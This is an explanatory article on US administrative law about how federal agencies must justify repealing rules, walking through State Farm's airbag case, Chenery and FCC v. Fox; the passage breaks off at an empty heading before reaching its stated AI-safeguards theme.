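# Explaining the Repeal of a Safety Rule: US Law on Agency Reversals and What It Implies for AI Safeguards

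## What US law asks of an agency that repeals a rule

Federal agencies in the United States write safety rules that have the force of law, and they can also repeal them. An agency that repeals a rule must explain why. If the explanation is poor, someone harmed by the repeal can sue, and a court can cancel it even if Congress left the agency free to keep or drop the rule. The leading cases concern cars, broadcasting, overtime pay, immigration and e-cigarettes, but the doctrine applies in the same way when an agency repeals a rule about artificial intelligence.

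### How an agency makes a rule, and unmakes it

A federal agency carries out particular statutes for the government. Agencies make rules that bind the public, bring enforcement cases, and grant or refuse licenses and benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). In 1966, for example, Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to issue vehicle standards that were practicable and objective and that met the need for safety. It left the choice of devices largely to the department, which gave the job to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

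The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure for rulemaking. A rule that binds people as a statute does must normally go through notice and comment, which the Supreme Court described in three steps in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015). The agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule, ordinarily in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then lets anyone interested submit data, views or arguments, and it must consider and answer the significant ones. When it issues the final rule, it must include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) notes that in practice these statements often run to extensive preambles, in which the agency answers the comments and records how it reached its decision. A court that later reviews the agency's action looks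 mainly there for its reasons.

Repeal normally follows the same procedure, because the Act defines "rule making" as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule". To rescind a binding rule, an agency must therefore propose the rescission, take comments on it and publish its reasons. A new rule usually can't take effect until thirty days after publication, but the *Administrative Procedure Act* exempts a rule that "relieves a restriction", as many repeals do.

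An agency can also skip notice and comment for good cause, meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The requirement doesn't cover military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, general statements of policy, or interpretive rules, in which an agency tells the public how it reads the law without adding to it. *Perez* was about an interpretive rule. In 2006 the Department of Labor advised that mortgage-loan officers were exempt from overtime pay. In 2010 it withdrew the advice and took the opposite view without giving notice. The Supreme Court allowed this because the department had not needed comments to issue the first interpretation and so did not need them to replace it. But the justices also pointed out that companies could still challenge such a switch as arbitrary, so an agency still needs a reason for it.

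### The test a court applies

To sue over a repeal, a challenger must show a concrete injury that the repeal caused and that a court could remedy, and the agency's action must be final. In the leading case on repeals, which concerned car safety, insurance companies brought the challenge.

Once a case is properly in court, section 706 of the Act, *Scope of review* in the U.S. Code (2011), sets the standard. Under section 706(2)(A), a court must "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in ...". A repeal can also fail under neighboring clauses if the agency exceeded its statutory powers or ignored a required procedure. Arbitrary-and-capricious review examines the quality of the agency's reasoning on a matter it had the authority to decide.

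The words "arbitrary" and "capricious" are vague. The working standard comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which rejected NHTSA's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Court then listed four ways in which an agency would normally fail to meet this standard. To see how they differ, suppose that an agency repeals a rule requiring blade guards on industrial saws, under a statute that requires it to weigh workers' safety against cost.

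- **Improper factors.** The agency relied on something that Congress did not intend it to consider. It repeals the saw rule to help domestic saw makers against foreign competitors, which is no part of its job under the statute.
- **An important aspect ignored.** The agency "entirely failed to consider" part of the problem. It adds up the cost of the guards and never mentions the injuries they prevent.
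- **An explanation contrary to the evidence.** The agency justifies the repeal by asserting that workers take the guards off, while its own inspectors found nearly all of them in place.
- **Implausibility.** The reason is so odd that neither a difference of view nor expert judgment could account for it. The agency predicts, with nothing to back it up, that workers without guards will be so careful that injuries will fall.

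Some of these failings require a court to engage with the subject more than others do. A judge can spot an ignored issue by comparing the agency's statement with the record, without forming a view about saws. Deciding whether an explanation is implausible requires more judgment about the subject, so there is a greater risk that her policy preferences will influence the ruling.

The Supreme Court called this review "narrow", meaning that a judge may not substitute her own judgment for the agency's and may have to uphold a repeal she thinks foolish. In *State Farm*, the government had wanted an even weaker review, like the minimal check for rationality that courts apply to statutes under the Constitution's due process clause. The justices refused to give an agency's decision the same deference as an act of Congress. In April 2025 a unanimous Supreme Court repeated the "narrow" standard in *Food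 and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a case about flavored e-cigarettes.

### Why repeal is not the same as doing nothing

The car makers in *State Farm* argued that courts should review the repeal of a safety rule as lightly as a refusal to issue one, since both leave the public without the rule. The Supreme Court rejected this, partly because the vehicle-safety statute mentioned orders "establishing" and "revoking" a standard together and provided for review of both. Its other reason applies to agencies generally. An agency that repeals a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment about how best to carry out the statute, and the Court presumed that a settled policy serves the statute's aims until the agency explains otherwise. The agency therefore owes a reasoned analysis for the change, beyond what it might owe for never having acted. Later cases on what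 that analysis requires make up the change-in-position doctrine. The Court accepted that rules need not last forever and that a repeal may be easier to justify than a new rule because it may impose fewer costs. But changed circumstances can call for a revised or even a stricter rule as readily as for no rule, and the standard of review is the same whether the agency is adding regulation or removing it.

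### Only the reasons the agency gave at the time

A court reviewing a repeal asks whether the agency gave a good argument for it when it acted, not whether one exists. Courts are far more lenient with statutes and lower-court rulings. As Stack (2007) observes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, they regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeals court can affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

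The rule that courts judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency gave for it comes from a dispute about shares. Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was reviewing their plans to reorganize the company. Under the last plan, those shares would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The Commission accepted that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price, but it refused to let them convert the shares because, it said, the courts had already established principles of fairness that forbade such purchases. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The Commission's lawyers defended the order on a different ground, arguing that managers control the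 timing of a reorganization and that the Commission knew from long experience how much this matters. That might well have been a sound reason, but the Court would not uphold the order for a reason the Commission had not relied on when it made the order.

The justices compared the agency to a jury. When a case depends on a fact that only a jury can find, an appeals court does not find that fact itself to save the verdict. Similarly, if Congress has given a policy judgment to an agency and the agency has not made it, judges cannot make it on the agency's behalf, even when they would like to uphold the result.

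When the case came back, the Commission studied the problem again, refused the managers again, and this time rested its decision on the statute and its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. For the managers, the Commission's first defeat had achieved little except delay. But it had required the Commission to deal with the problem "afresh", as the 1947 opinion put it, which left open the possibility that the Commission would change its mind. The justices also required agencies to state the basis for their decisions clearly, since a court should not have to guess at the theory behind an agency's action. *State Farm* softens this requirement a little, since a court will uphold an imperfectly written decision if it can reasonably make out the agency's reasoning.

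A court will generally disregard even a good justification for a repeal if the agency's lawyers first offer it when the case reaches court. Lawyers call such a reason a "post hoc rationalization". In *State Farm*, NHTSA's defenders offered several about airbags, and the Supreme Court declined to consider any of them.

### What happens when the agency loses

A court that finds a repeal arbitrary can vacate it, remand it to the agency for a new decision, or do both. Vacating a repeal strips it of legal effect, which ordinarily puts the old rule back in force. After a remand, the agency may keep the old rule, amend it, or repeal it again with better reasons.

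Courts ordinarily vacate a repeal that the agency has not adequately explained. Lower courts sometimes remand without vacating, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on the practice, according to the Congressional Research Service in *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). The repeal then stays in effect while the agency rewrites its explanation, so the people the old rule protected go without it even though they won their case.

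Courts and the Department of Justice also disagree about whom vacating a rule affects. The department has argued since 2018 that "set aside" only lets a court disregard an unlawful rule as between the parties to the case. When it made this argument to the Supreme Court in 2022, Chief Justice Roberts replied that judges on his old court vacated regulations "five times before breakfast". The argument gained some strength in 2025, when the justices limited nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA*, but they did not decide whether courts can vacate a rule for everyone. Lower courts have continued to hold that they can, as JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* recounts. The department's view is hard to apply to repeals of safety rules, because the challengers are often people whom the old rule protected, and a court can hardly restore a car-safety standard for one insurance company alone.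 Justice Kavanaugh has argued more generally that such plaintiffs would effectively have no remedy if courts could not vacate a rule in full.

An agency's mistake does not always lead to a remand, because section 706 also requires courts to consider whether the error was harmful. In *Wages and White Lion*, the Supreme Court accepted that a remand can be pointless, for instance when an agency made many findings and only one was unsound. The Court did not settle the exact boundary between that principle and the *Chenery* rule.

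### Whom the duty binds

The Act covers "each authority of the Government of the United States", with listed exceptions that include Congress and the courts. It therefore applies to both the executive departments and the independent regulatory commissions.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts sued the President and others after losing a House seat following the 1990 census, and the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Act. The Court applied *Franklin* again in *Dalton v. Specter*, a dispute over the closing of military bases. Kovacs (2020), in *Constraining the Statutory President*, stresses that even when a President's power comes purely from a statute, he need not give public notice, take comments or explain himself as an agency must. A President can therefore revoke a predecessor's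 executive order without giving the reasons the Act would require from an agency. But an agency that repeals a rule because the President told it to must still give its own explanation.

Private companies are not authorities of the government, so this Act does not require a company to give reasons when it drops a safety promise. The company may still be accountable to its customers or under other laws.

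For an agency that is bound, the requirements in *State Farm* and the cases after it come down to five questions, which a drafter has to answer before the repeal is published:

1. Which parts of the old rule does the new reason defeat?
2. Does the agency admit that it is changing its position?
3. Does it answer the findings it made when it adopted the old rule?
4. Who relied on the rule, and what do they stand to lose?
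5. Is the ground for the repeal one that the law allows?

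## Addressing the options the old rule already contained: the airbag case

An agency can have a sound reason for repealing part of a rule and still lose in court for repealing the whole rule. That happened to NHTSA, the car-safety agency, in *State Farm*. In 1981 it found fault with one kind of seatbelt and for that reason repealed a standard that car makers could also meet with airbags. All nine justices agreed that it should have explained why it was dropping the airbag option too. They split five to four on whether it had adequately explained its doubts about the belt.

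### Twelve years and sixty notices

The original 1967 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, required seatbelts in every car, but most people didn't buckle them. In 1969 the Department of Transportation therefore proposed requiring "passive" restraints, which work without the occupant doing anything except getting in and shutting the door. These include airbags, which inflate from the dashboard or steering column in a crash, and automatic belts, which hang from the door and move into place as it closes.

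The 1969 proposal was about airbags, and at first no other technology could meet the requirement. In 1971 the department also allowed automatic belts, provided that their emergency release did not separate the belt. NHTSA dropped that condition in April 1974, when it accepted a car maker's suggestion of an ordinary buckle for cars that also had a warning buzzer and an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the occupant fastens the belt. Drivers hated interlocks, and in October Congress banned any standard that required or permitted them. NHTSA removed the interlock from its rule but kept the buckle. From then on a maker could comply by installing an automatic belt that anyone could undo and leave undone, and this type of belt led to the 1981 repeal.

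By the Supreme Court's count, the Department of Transportation issued about 60 rulemaking notices on automatic crash protection as it imposed the requirement, amended it, rescinded it, imposed it again and rescinded it again. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months. Adams's 1977 version of the standard required automatic protection in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. The department estimated that these restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

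Challengers from opposite sides sued over the standard, some arguing that the evidence for it was too thin. The court upheld it in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*. Congress had reserved the power to veto the standard but did not use it. In July 1980, NHTSA was still reporting that road experience had confirmed its estimates.

A new administration took office in January 1981. In February Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the matter, citing the car industry's troubles, and in April the department delayed the rule by a year and proposed to repeal it. The White House announced both steps in a package of measures to help car makers. NHTSA issued the final repeal in October. According to the abstract of the notice, *Federal motor vehicle safety standards occupant crash protection*, the requirement would have applied to large and mid-size cars from September 1, 1982, and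 to small cars a year later. NHTSA therefore repealed the rule before it took effect, but the courts still required a reasoned explanation.

### The reason for the repeal

The car makers had changed their plans, though NHTSA's view of the technology was the same. In 1977 the agency had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 it expected about 99% to have automatic belts, and most of those belts to be detachable.

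The evidence for this forecast was patchy. Of the sixteen manufacturers that took part in the rulemaking, two said outright that they would use detachable belts, three more expected to, five predicted that the industry in general would, and six did not address the question. The D.C. Circuit judges accepted the forecast anyway in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982), the first ruling on the insurers' challenge. They expected the agency to know better than a court how an industry will comply with a rule.

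The rest of the explanation followed from the forecast. Once someone detaches an automatic belt, it is no better than an ordinary belt, because he has to reattach it to use it again. NHTSA therefore thought it could no longer predict that the rule would increase belt use much. It estimated that the rule would cost about $1 billion a year, or an average of $89 per car, and considered this unreasonable for a benefit that might be minimal. It also feared that drivers who had to pay for a useless belt would turn against safety regulation in general.

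The D.C. Circuit set the repeal aside, partly because Congress had come close to endorsing the rule. In 1980 the Senate and a majority of the House had backed a plan to make the largest manufacturers offer airbags on some models, but the plan never became law. The judges concluded from this and earlier votes that NHTSA needed especially convincing reasons for a repeal. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a vote that produces no statute does not make review stricter or more lenient. It applied the ordinary test and found that the repeal failed.

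### Why the reason did not reach airbags

The justices started from the standard's purpose, which was to protect people automatically. The standard gave carmakers two ways to do this, and nothing in its long history suggested that the department would drop both if one failed. The department had added automatic belts after airbags, and only because it believed they were equally effective. As long as that was true, it made no difference how many carmakers chose each.

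The 1981 finding was about detachable belts. The Supreme Court reasoned that even if the finding was entirely correct, by itself it supported at most an amendment to stop carmakers from using those belts to comply with the rule. It cast no doubt on the need for automatic protection or on the value of airbags.

In its analysis of the repeal's costs and benefits, NHTSA wrote that it had no basis for changing its earlier conclusion that basic airbag technology was sound. Given that conclusion and a statute meant to reduce traffic deaths, the logical response to a flawed seatbelt design was to require airbags, or at least to explain why not. NHTSA did neither, and "not one sentence" of its statement on the repeal discussed an airbags-only rule.

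The agency seems to have omitted the airbag issue on purpose. The D.C. Circuit quoted passages in which the agency declined to estimate what airbags would cost or how many lives they would save because, it said, carmakers did not intend to install them. The agency wrote that the airbag issue was not "squarely before the Agency". Yet it used 15 pages of the same 280-page analysis to discuss whether to exempt the middle front seat, a question that mattered only if the standard survived.

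This reasoning was circular. Makers planned few airbags because the rule allowed them to use belts instead. Under an airbags-only rule, every new car would have had airbags, and they would have been much cheaper. NHTSA estimated $200 to $330 per car if all cars had them, against as much as $1,200 if makers produced only 10,000 a year. The makers' plans were good evidence of what would happen under the existing rule, but very weak evidence of what would happen under an amended one.

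The industry's preference could not justify the repeal either. For nearly a decade, car makers had fought what the U.S. Supreme Court called "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag, and they had lost. Congress had passed the 1966 statute because the industry was not responsive enough to safety, and the statute allowed NHTSA to set standards that would force makers to develop better technology. The justices reasoned that if the agency should not excuse makers for failing to develop safer cars, it certainly could not revoke a standard that existing technology already met because makers had chosen a design that did not work.

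At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the carmakers' lawyer Lloyd Cutler told the justices that many drivers felt uneasy about airbags. He said General Motors had committed to putting 100,000 airbag-equipped cars on the road each year in the mid-1970s but had sold only 10,000. The written briefs raised difficulties with fitting airbags in small cars. Any of these might have been a respectable reason for the repeal, but the lawyers raised them too late for the Court to consider.

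NHTSA lost on airbags because its reason for rescinding the rule was about automatic seatbelts. Wiseman and Wright (2020) take the main lesson of the case to be that agencies cannot rescind rules simply because administrators dislike them. That is true, but it understates the airbag holding, since NHTSA had a better reason than dislike.

### Which alternatives an agency has to discuss

The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Rex Lee, told the justices that NHTSA had no duty to consider airbags or nondetachable belts before it repealed the rule. He argued that only the agency's own regulation, not the statute, had required automatic restraints, and that an agency may revoke its own regulation. He added that the repeal did not prevent NHTSA from adopting an airbag rule later.

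Lee was right about the statute, but the duty to discuss airbags came from NHTSA's 1977 judgment that they were effective and worth their cost. The agency still held that view in 1981, so it could not drop the whole rule "without any consideration whatsoever" of keeping the airbag part. His second point doesn't help much either. A later airbag rule was possible, but in the meantime makers would have no duty to install any automatic protection, and the agency had to explain that choice.

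The manufacturers objected that by ordering an agency to study airbags, a court would be dictating its procedures. They relied on *Vermont Yankee*, a 1978 decision in which the Supreme Court barred judges from imposing their own procedural requirements on agencies. The justices answered that they were not prescribing any procedure, and that an agency need not consider every policy alternative or every device "conceivable by the mind of man". They held that the agency did have to consider airbags, because these were "a technological alternative within the ambit of the existing Standard".

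Some ideas raised in the case were not options under the existing rule. One justice asked State Farm's lawyer whether enforcing the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit might save as many lives, but that was never a way to comply with Standard 208. The D.C. Circuit had also faulted NHTSA for ignoring Coleman's 500,000-car trial, which Adams had rejected in 1977. The Supreme Court instead based its decision on airbags and nondetachable belts, either of which a carmaker could lawfully have used under the rule.

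In a separate opinion joined by three colleagues, Justice William Rehnquist gave probably the handiest version of the test. NHTSA owed an explanation for these two devices because they "were explicitly approved in the Standard the agency was rescinding". A drafter can usually find such options by reading the old rule and the statement that accompanied it. The test is harder to apply to rules that set a performance target and leave the method open. Under such a rule, an option that the agency studied and counted on when it set the target looks much more like the airbag than one that a commenter thought up during the repeal.

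Cutler also objected that NHTSA would have needed another notice and another round of comments before it could adopt an airbags-only rule, because the April 1981 notice had not included one among its possible amendments. The Court did not decide whether he was right, but said that the extra work would not justify revoking the rule even if he was. It added in a footnote that NHTSA could have suspended or delayed the requirement in the meantime.

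This requires fairly little of an agency. NHTSA did not have to adopt an airbags-only rule, and Rehnquist wrote that it could still rescind the entire standard if it had a rational explanation.

### Would people wear the belts?

NHTSA had at least given reasons for its decision on detachable belts, and the justices found this issue closer. The dispute was over how much the rule would increase seatbelt use. In 1981, about 11% of American motorists wore seatbelts. NHTSA calculated that the rule would justify its cost if that figure rose by 13 percentage points, to 24%, but said it could not reliably predict an increase of even 5 points.

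The only experience with automatic belts came from two small car models, and most of the buyers had chosen the belts. Between 1975 and 1980 Volkswagen sold about 350,000 Rabbits with automatic belts. General Motors sold 8,000 Chevettes with them in the 1978 and 1979 model years and 13,000 in 1980. NHTSA compared belt use in these cars with belt use in the same models fitted with manual belts.

| Car | Ignition interlock | Use of manual belts | Use of automatic belts | Difference |
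|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit | Yes | 34% | 84% | 50 points |
| Chevette, 1978–79 | Yes | 34% | 72% | 38 points |
| Chevette, 1980 | No | 31% | 70% | 39 points |

Belt use more than doubled in every case, and the smallest gain is nearly three times the 13 points that the rule needed. But even with manual belts, about a third of the people in these cars buckled up, compared with 11% of motorists nationally, so it is hard to say what the figures imply for everyone else.

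NHTSA tried two methods, which the D.C. Circuit illustrated with another set of Volkswagen data, in which belt use rose from 36% to 81%. If automatic belts add a fixed number of percentage points, national use would rise by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, more than double the 24% that the rule needed. If they multiply use by a fixed factor, here about 2.3, national use would reach only about 25%, barely above the target. For the cars in the table, addition gives 49% to 61%, but multiplication gives only 23% to 27%. Under multiplication, the more cautious method, the older Chevettes fall just short of the target before any allowance for their interlocks.

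### Why NHTSA could discount the studies

NHTSA allowed for several reasons why belt use might be higher in Rabbits and Chevettes with automatic belts than it would be under the rule. Both were subcompacts, and people wear belts more often in small cars. Rabbit owners were richer and better educated than average, both of which are also associated with higher belt use. Most buyers had chosen the automatic belts, but the rule would put them in every car.

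Its main point, though, was that the Rabbit had an interlock, which kept the car from starting until the driver fastened the belt. No standard could now require or permit such a device. NHTSA attributed four-fifths of the increase to the interlock. If that is right, the belt itself accounted for only 10 of the Rabbit's 50 points, fewer than the 13 the rule needed.

The D.C. Circuit found these arguments very weak and cited NHTSA's own analysis against them. Some buyers had not known their car had automatic belts, or had accepted them because the car had other features they wanted. Chevette owners were not especially rich or educated. In one survey, 67% of Volkswagen owners said they would use the belts without an interlock. The most awkward evidence for the agency came from the 1980 Chevette. General Motors had removed its interlock, and the gain in belt use was 39 points, compared with 38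 when the car had one.

NHTSA had an answer to the Chevette figures. On the 1980 model, only the lap part of the belt came undone. Cutler explained at the U.S. Supreme Court argument that the shoulder part then went slack but stayed in place and annoyed the occupant. Carmakers were now planning a belt that people could unbuckle and stow out of the way, and nobody had measured how often drivers would use one.

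The Supreme Court sided with the agency on this point. It said judges should be most reluctant to intervene on questions like whether field studies apply to a wider population, and that NHTSA was free to conclude that these did not. The concession removed the best evidence that the rule would work, but the agency still lost, because doubt about the studies left it with no reliable evidence in either direction.

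### What uncertainty can justify

The manufacturers argued that "substantial uncertainty" about whether a regulation will work is enough by itself to justify repealing it. The D.C. Circuit had come close to the opposite rule, that an agency must keep a regulation when its effect is uncertain. It asked for evidence that belt use would not rise by 13 percentage points and found "not one iota" of it.

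The Supreme Court took a position between these. An agency may decline to issue a safety standard, or repeal one, because it doubts that the standard will work. It does not need direct evidence that the rule will fail, since data often do not settle a question and the agency then has to use its judgment. But it must explain the evidence it has and how it got from there to its decision, and merely citing "substantial uncertainty" does not do that. Generally it must also explain why it is repealing the rule now instead of looking for more evidence first.

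During the argument, one justice described an official who reads all the comments on a proposed repeal and then writes only that there is more uncertainty than there was in 1977. James Fitzpatrick, who argued for State Farm, replied that such a repeal would be open to challenge because the official had given no basis for the change. Under the majority's rule, he was right. The official doesn't explain why he is uncertain, or why finding out would be impossible or not worth the wait. NHTSA might have learned more by running surveys or trying out prototypes of the new belt, as the D.C. Circuit suggested.

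### Inertia

The majority faulted NHTSA for overlooking a difference between the new automatic belts and manual ones. The agency had stressed that a detached automatic belt is just like a manual belt. But a driver has to buckle a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps protecting him until someone detaches it again.

Most people who went without belts were not opposed to them. In surveys for NHTSA, 20% to 40% of the public disliked wearing belts, but a larger share forgot or found them a bother. Based on other surveys, the agency reported that 40% to 50% of people wore belts at least some of the time. For these occasional users, inertia works against using a manual belt but in favor of using an automatic one. The majority thought there were grounds to expect a substantial increase in belt use among them. It left the prediction to NHTSA but told the agency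 to apply its expertise to the question.

A rough illustration, which is not in the opinion, shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose 40% of motorists are occasional users. To raise national belt use by 13 points, about one in three of them (13 out of 40) would have to become regular users. A 5-point increase would require one in eight. These estimates favor the rule because they assume that occasional users never wear belts now. If occasional users already account for all of the current 11%, only 29 points are left to gain, and a 13-point increase would require about 45% of that.

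So inertia might have been enough to justify the rule, but that was far from certain. An agency could have looked at these numbers and decided either way. But NHTSA did not comment on its surveys of public attitudes in the statement explaining the repeal.

Rehnquist and the three justices who joined him thought the explanation adequate, though "by no means a model". In their view, NHTSA had reasonably set aside studies of owners who had voluntarily bought cars with interlocks. The agency had acknowledged that belt use would probably rise somewhat, but concluded that the rise would be small and not worth the cost. Rehnquist considered this a rational connection between the facts and the agency's choice. He added that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for reappraising a program.

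The majority and the dissent disagree about how specifically an agency must answer an argument that arises from its own research. The majority seems to have the stronger argument on this record, since forgetfulness was a leading explanation for low belt use in NHTSA's surveys and automatic belts were designed to address it. But the dissent points to a real danger that review meant to be narrow can become demanding, because a judge who reads a record this large will almost always find something the agency treated too briefly.

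Bolinder (2026) would make judicial review narrower than either side did, requiring a challenger to show that the agency acted on a whim or without reasoning. NHTSA's treatment of detachable belts would easily pass that test, but its treatment of airbags would still fail because the agency gave no reasoning about an airbags-only rule.

The mistake about inertia also affected the agency's other two reasons for the repeal. NHTSA had found the cost unreasonable because the benefit might be minimal, and it feared a public backlash because people would be paying for belts that did little. Both conclusions depended on its prediction about belt use. The Court accepted that costs mattered, but since NHTSA had to reconsider the prediction, it had to reconsider the costs too.

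### The belt that does not come off

Standard 208 also allowed automatic belts that do not detach. These "continuous" belts have a spool that releases extra webbing to let people out in an emergency. They meet NHTSA's main objection completely, since nobody can unbuckle one and put it away.

The agency did not mention an airbags-only rule. It did mention nondetachable belts, but it grouped them with the ignition interlock as "use-compelling features". It rejected the whole group because such features could make it harder to get out of a car after a crash, many people had an irrational fear of being trapped, and the public had reacted badly to interlocks.

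The majority found that these reasons did not fit the continuous belt. In 1978 NHTSA had let General Motors use the spool release and said it did not expect serious problems with getting out of the car. It could change its mind, but it had to explain why. The comparison with interlocks was also weak, because a continuous belt does not stop a car from starting. The D.C. Circuit had traced NHTSA's concern about the fear of being trapped to a study in which 7% of respondents gave that fear as a reason for not wearing a belt.

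Cutler used sales figures to try to fill the gap. General Motors had offered the 1980 Chevette belt free for most of the year, spent a million dollars advertising it and promised salesmen $25 for each one they sold, but only about 3% of buyers took it. The D.C. Circuit had already refused to count such evidence of consumer resistance, because the lawyers had raised it, not the agency. NHTSA had also warned in its analysis that it might be fallacious to infer from voluntary sales how people would react to a requirement. And by Cutler's own account the Chevette belt could be detached, so its sales did not clearly show how people would respond to a belt that couldn't be.

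Only five justices joined this part of the opinion. However, Rehnquist's group agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it did not keep the continuous belt, so the Court was in effect unanimous on that point. The case went back to NHTSA, and the Department of Transportation later adopted a new standard that required automatic restraints, according to a Justice Department brief.

### Going through the old rule part by part

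A drafter can avoid NHTSA's mistake by going through the old rule before explaining its repeal. The drafter first lists everything the rule contains: the ways of complying with it, the people or products it covers, and the dates. The drafter then assumes that the new finding is entirely correct and asks whether each item would still work. If an item would, the agency has to keep it or give a separate reason for dropping it. The list for the 1977 standard would have looked roughly like this.

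| Part of the old rule | Does the finding about detachable belts defeat it? | What NHTSA wrote in 1981 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detachable automatic belts | Yes, if few more people would wear them | Belt use might hardly rise | An answer on inertia, according to five justices |
| Continuous automatic belts | No | Objections to "use-compelling features" as a group | Reasons specific to this belt |
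| Airbags | No | The technology is sound, but makers won't install it | Any reason for not requiring it |
| Middle front seat | No | Fifteen pages of analysis | Nothing that the courts identified |

The last row shows that thoroughness alone does not protect a repeal. NHTSA studied the seats carefully but skipped the question on which the repeal depended. An agency should discuss each item in proportion to how much of the old rule's benefit that item could still deliver, which for airbags was potentially thousands of lives saved a year.

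NHTSA could have supplied the missing explanation on airbags in a short passage that compared their price of $200 to $330 per car with the $89 average it had estimated for the rule, described the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, and said why it thought these drawbacks outweighed the lives that airbags would save. State Farm could still have challenged that reasoning as contrary to the evidence, but the justices would have had to review it under a narrow standard.

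## Admitting the change and answering earlier findings: FCC v. Fox

NHTSA lost the airbag case because it ignored options in its own rule. *State Farm* was less clear about how much extra explanation an agency owes just because it has changed its position. The Supreme Court took up that question in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), a dispute about swearing on live television. It held by five votes to four that a change of policy does not in itself require a stronger justification than a brand-new policy. The agency must admit the change and give good reasons for the new policy. It must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings or upsets plans people made under the old policy.

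### How the FCC changed its policy on swearing

Federal law bans indecent language from radio and television, and Congress has told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to enforce the ban between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The FCC first enforced the ban in 1975, over an afternoon radio broadcast of a twelve-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin kept repeating seven swearwords. The Supreme Court upheld that order in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), but two of the five justices in the majority said they were not deciding whether the FCC could punish a single stray swearword.

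For the next quarter of a century the FCC mostly took no action over isolated swearwords. In 1978 it said it would keep strictly to the narrow holding of *Pacifica*. In 1987 it extended enforcement beyond Carlin's seven words. It looked at context to decide whether a literal description of sex or excretion was indecent, but when a speaker swore only for emphasis or as an insult, it did not act unless the swearing was deliberate and repeated.

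The FCC gave up this distinction in March 2004. During an NBC broadcast of the Golden Globe Awards, the singer Bono used the F-word to say how brilliant his award was. The FCC's enforcement staff found this was not indecent, because he said the word once and wasn't describing sex. The full Commission overruled them, reasoning that the word always has a sexual connotation, that a blanket exemption would lead to more swearing, and that broadcasters could now easily bleep out a single word. It acknowledged that earlier decisions by the Commission and its staff conflicted with this ruling and declared them "no longer good law". It did not fine NBC, because those decisions would have allowed the broadcast.

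The Supreme Court case concerned two Fox broadcasts from before the change. At the 2002 Billboard Music Awards, the singer Cher used the F-word about her critics. At the 2003 awards, the television personality Nicole Richie used it and another swearword while describing how hard it is to clean cow dung off a Prada purse. About 2.5 million minors saw each show. In 2006 the FCC found both broadcasts indecent but again imposed no penalty.

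The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, set that decision aside. Its precedents required an agency changing a policy to explain why its original reasons were no longer decisive and why the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one. The D.C. Circuit had likewise described review as "heightened somewhat" when an agency reverses a policy.

### What the agency has to show

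Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act to support stricter review of changes. Section 706 requires courts to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld and, in a separate clause, to set aside arbitrary action. The Act therefore distinguishes failing to act from acting, but not an agency's first action on a subject from a later action that undoes it.

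*State Farm* was a more serious obstacle because the justices had asked there for a reasoned analysis of the change "beyond that which may be required" when an agency never acts. The Second Circuit had read the case as requiring extra justification whenever an agency changes course. Scalia pointed out that the sentence in *State Farm* compares repealing a rule with never making one, which an agency may need to explain only briefly, rather than with adopting one. On his reading, an agency must meet the same standard to repeal a safety rule as it did to adopt it.

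The Supreme Court then set out what an agency normally has to show when it changes policy:

1. It knows that it is changing its position.
2. The statute permits the new policy.
3. There are good reasons for the new policy.
4. It believes the new policy is better.

The fourth item takes no extra work, because courts infer the belief from the agency's deliberate change of course. The first is also easy, but an agency fails it by silently departing from a policy or disregarding a rule still on the books. The agency does not have to convince a judge that its new reasons are better than its old ones, because the court would then have to weigh the two policies itself, which narrow review is supposed to prevent.

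The FCC passed, mainly because it had been so blunt in 2004. In its 2006 order, it confused matters by arguing that Cher's remark would have violated even the old policy. Scalia said this argument "may not be entirely convincing" but considered it harmless, since the FCC plainly knew it was making a change and had declined to impose penalties for that reason. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, took the same argument as a sign that the FCC had not fully faced the change it was making. A drafter gains little by arguing both that the agency has not really changed its position and that any change is justified, because denying the change invites a court to doubt whether the agency was aware of it.

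### When good reasons are not enough

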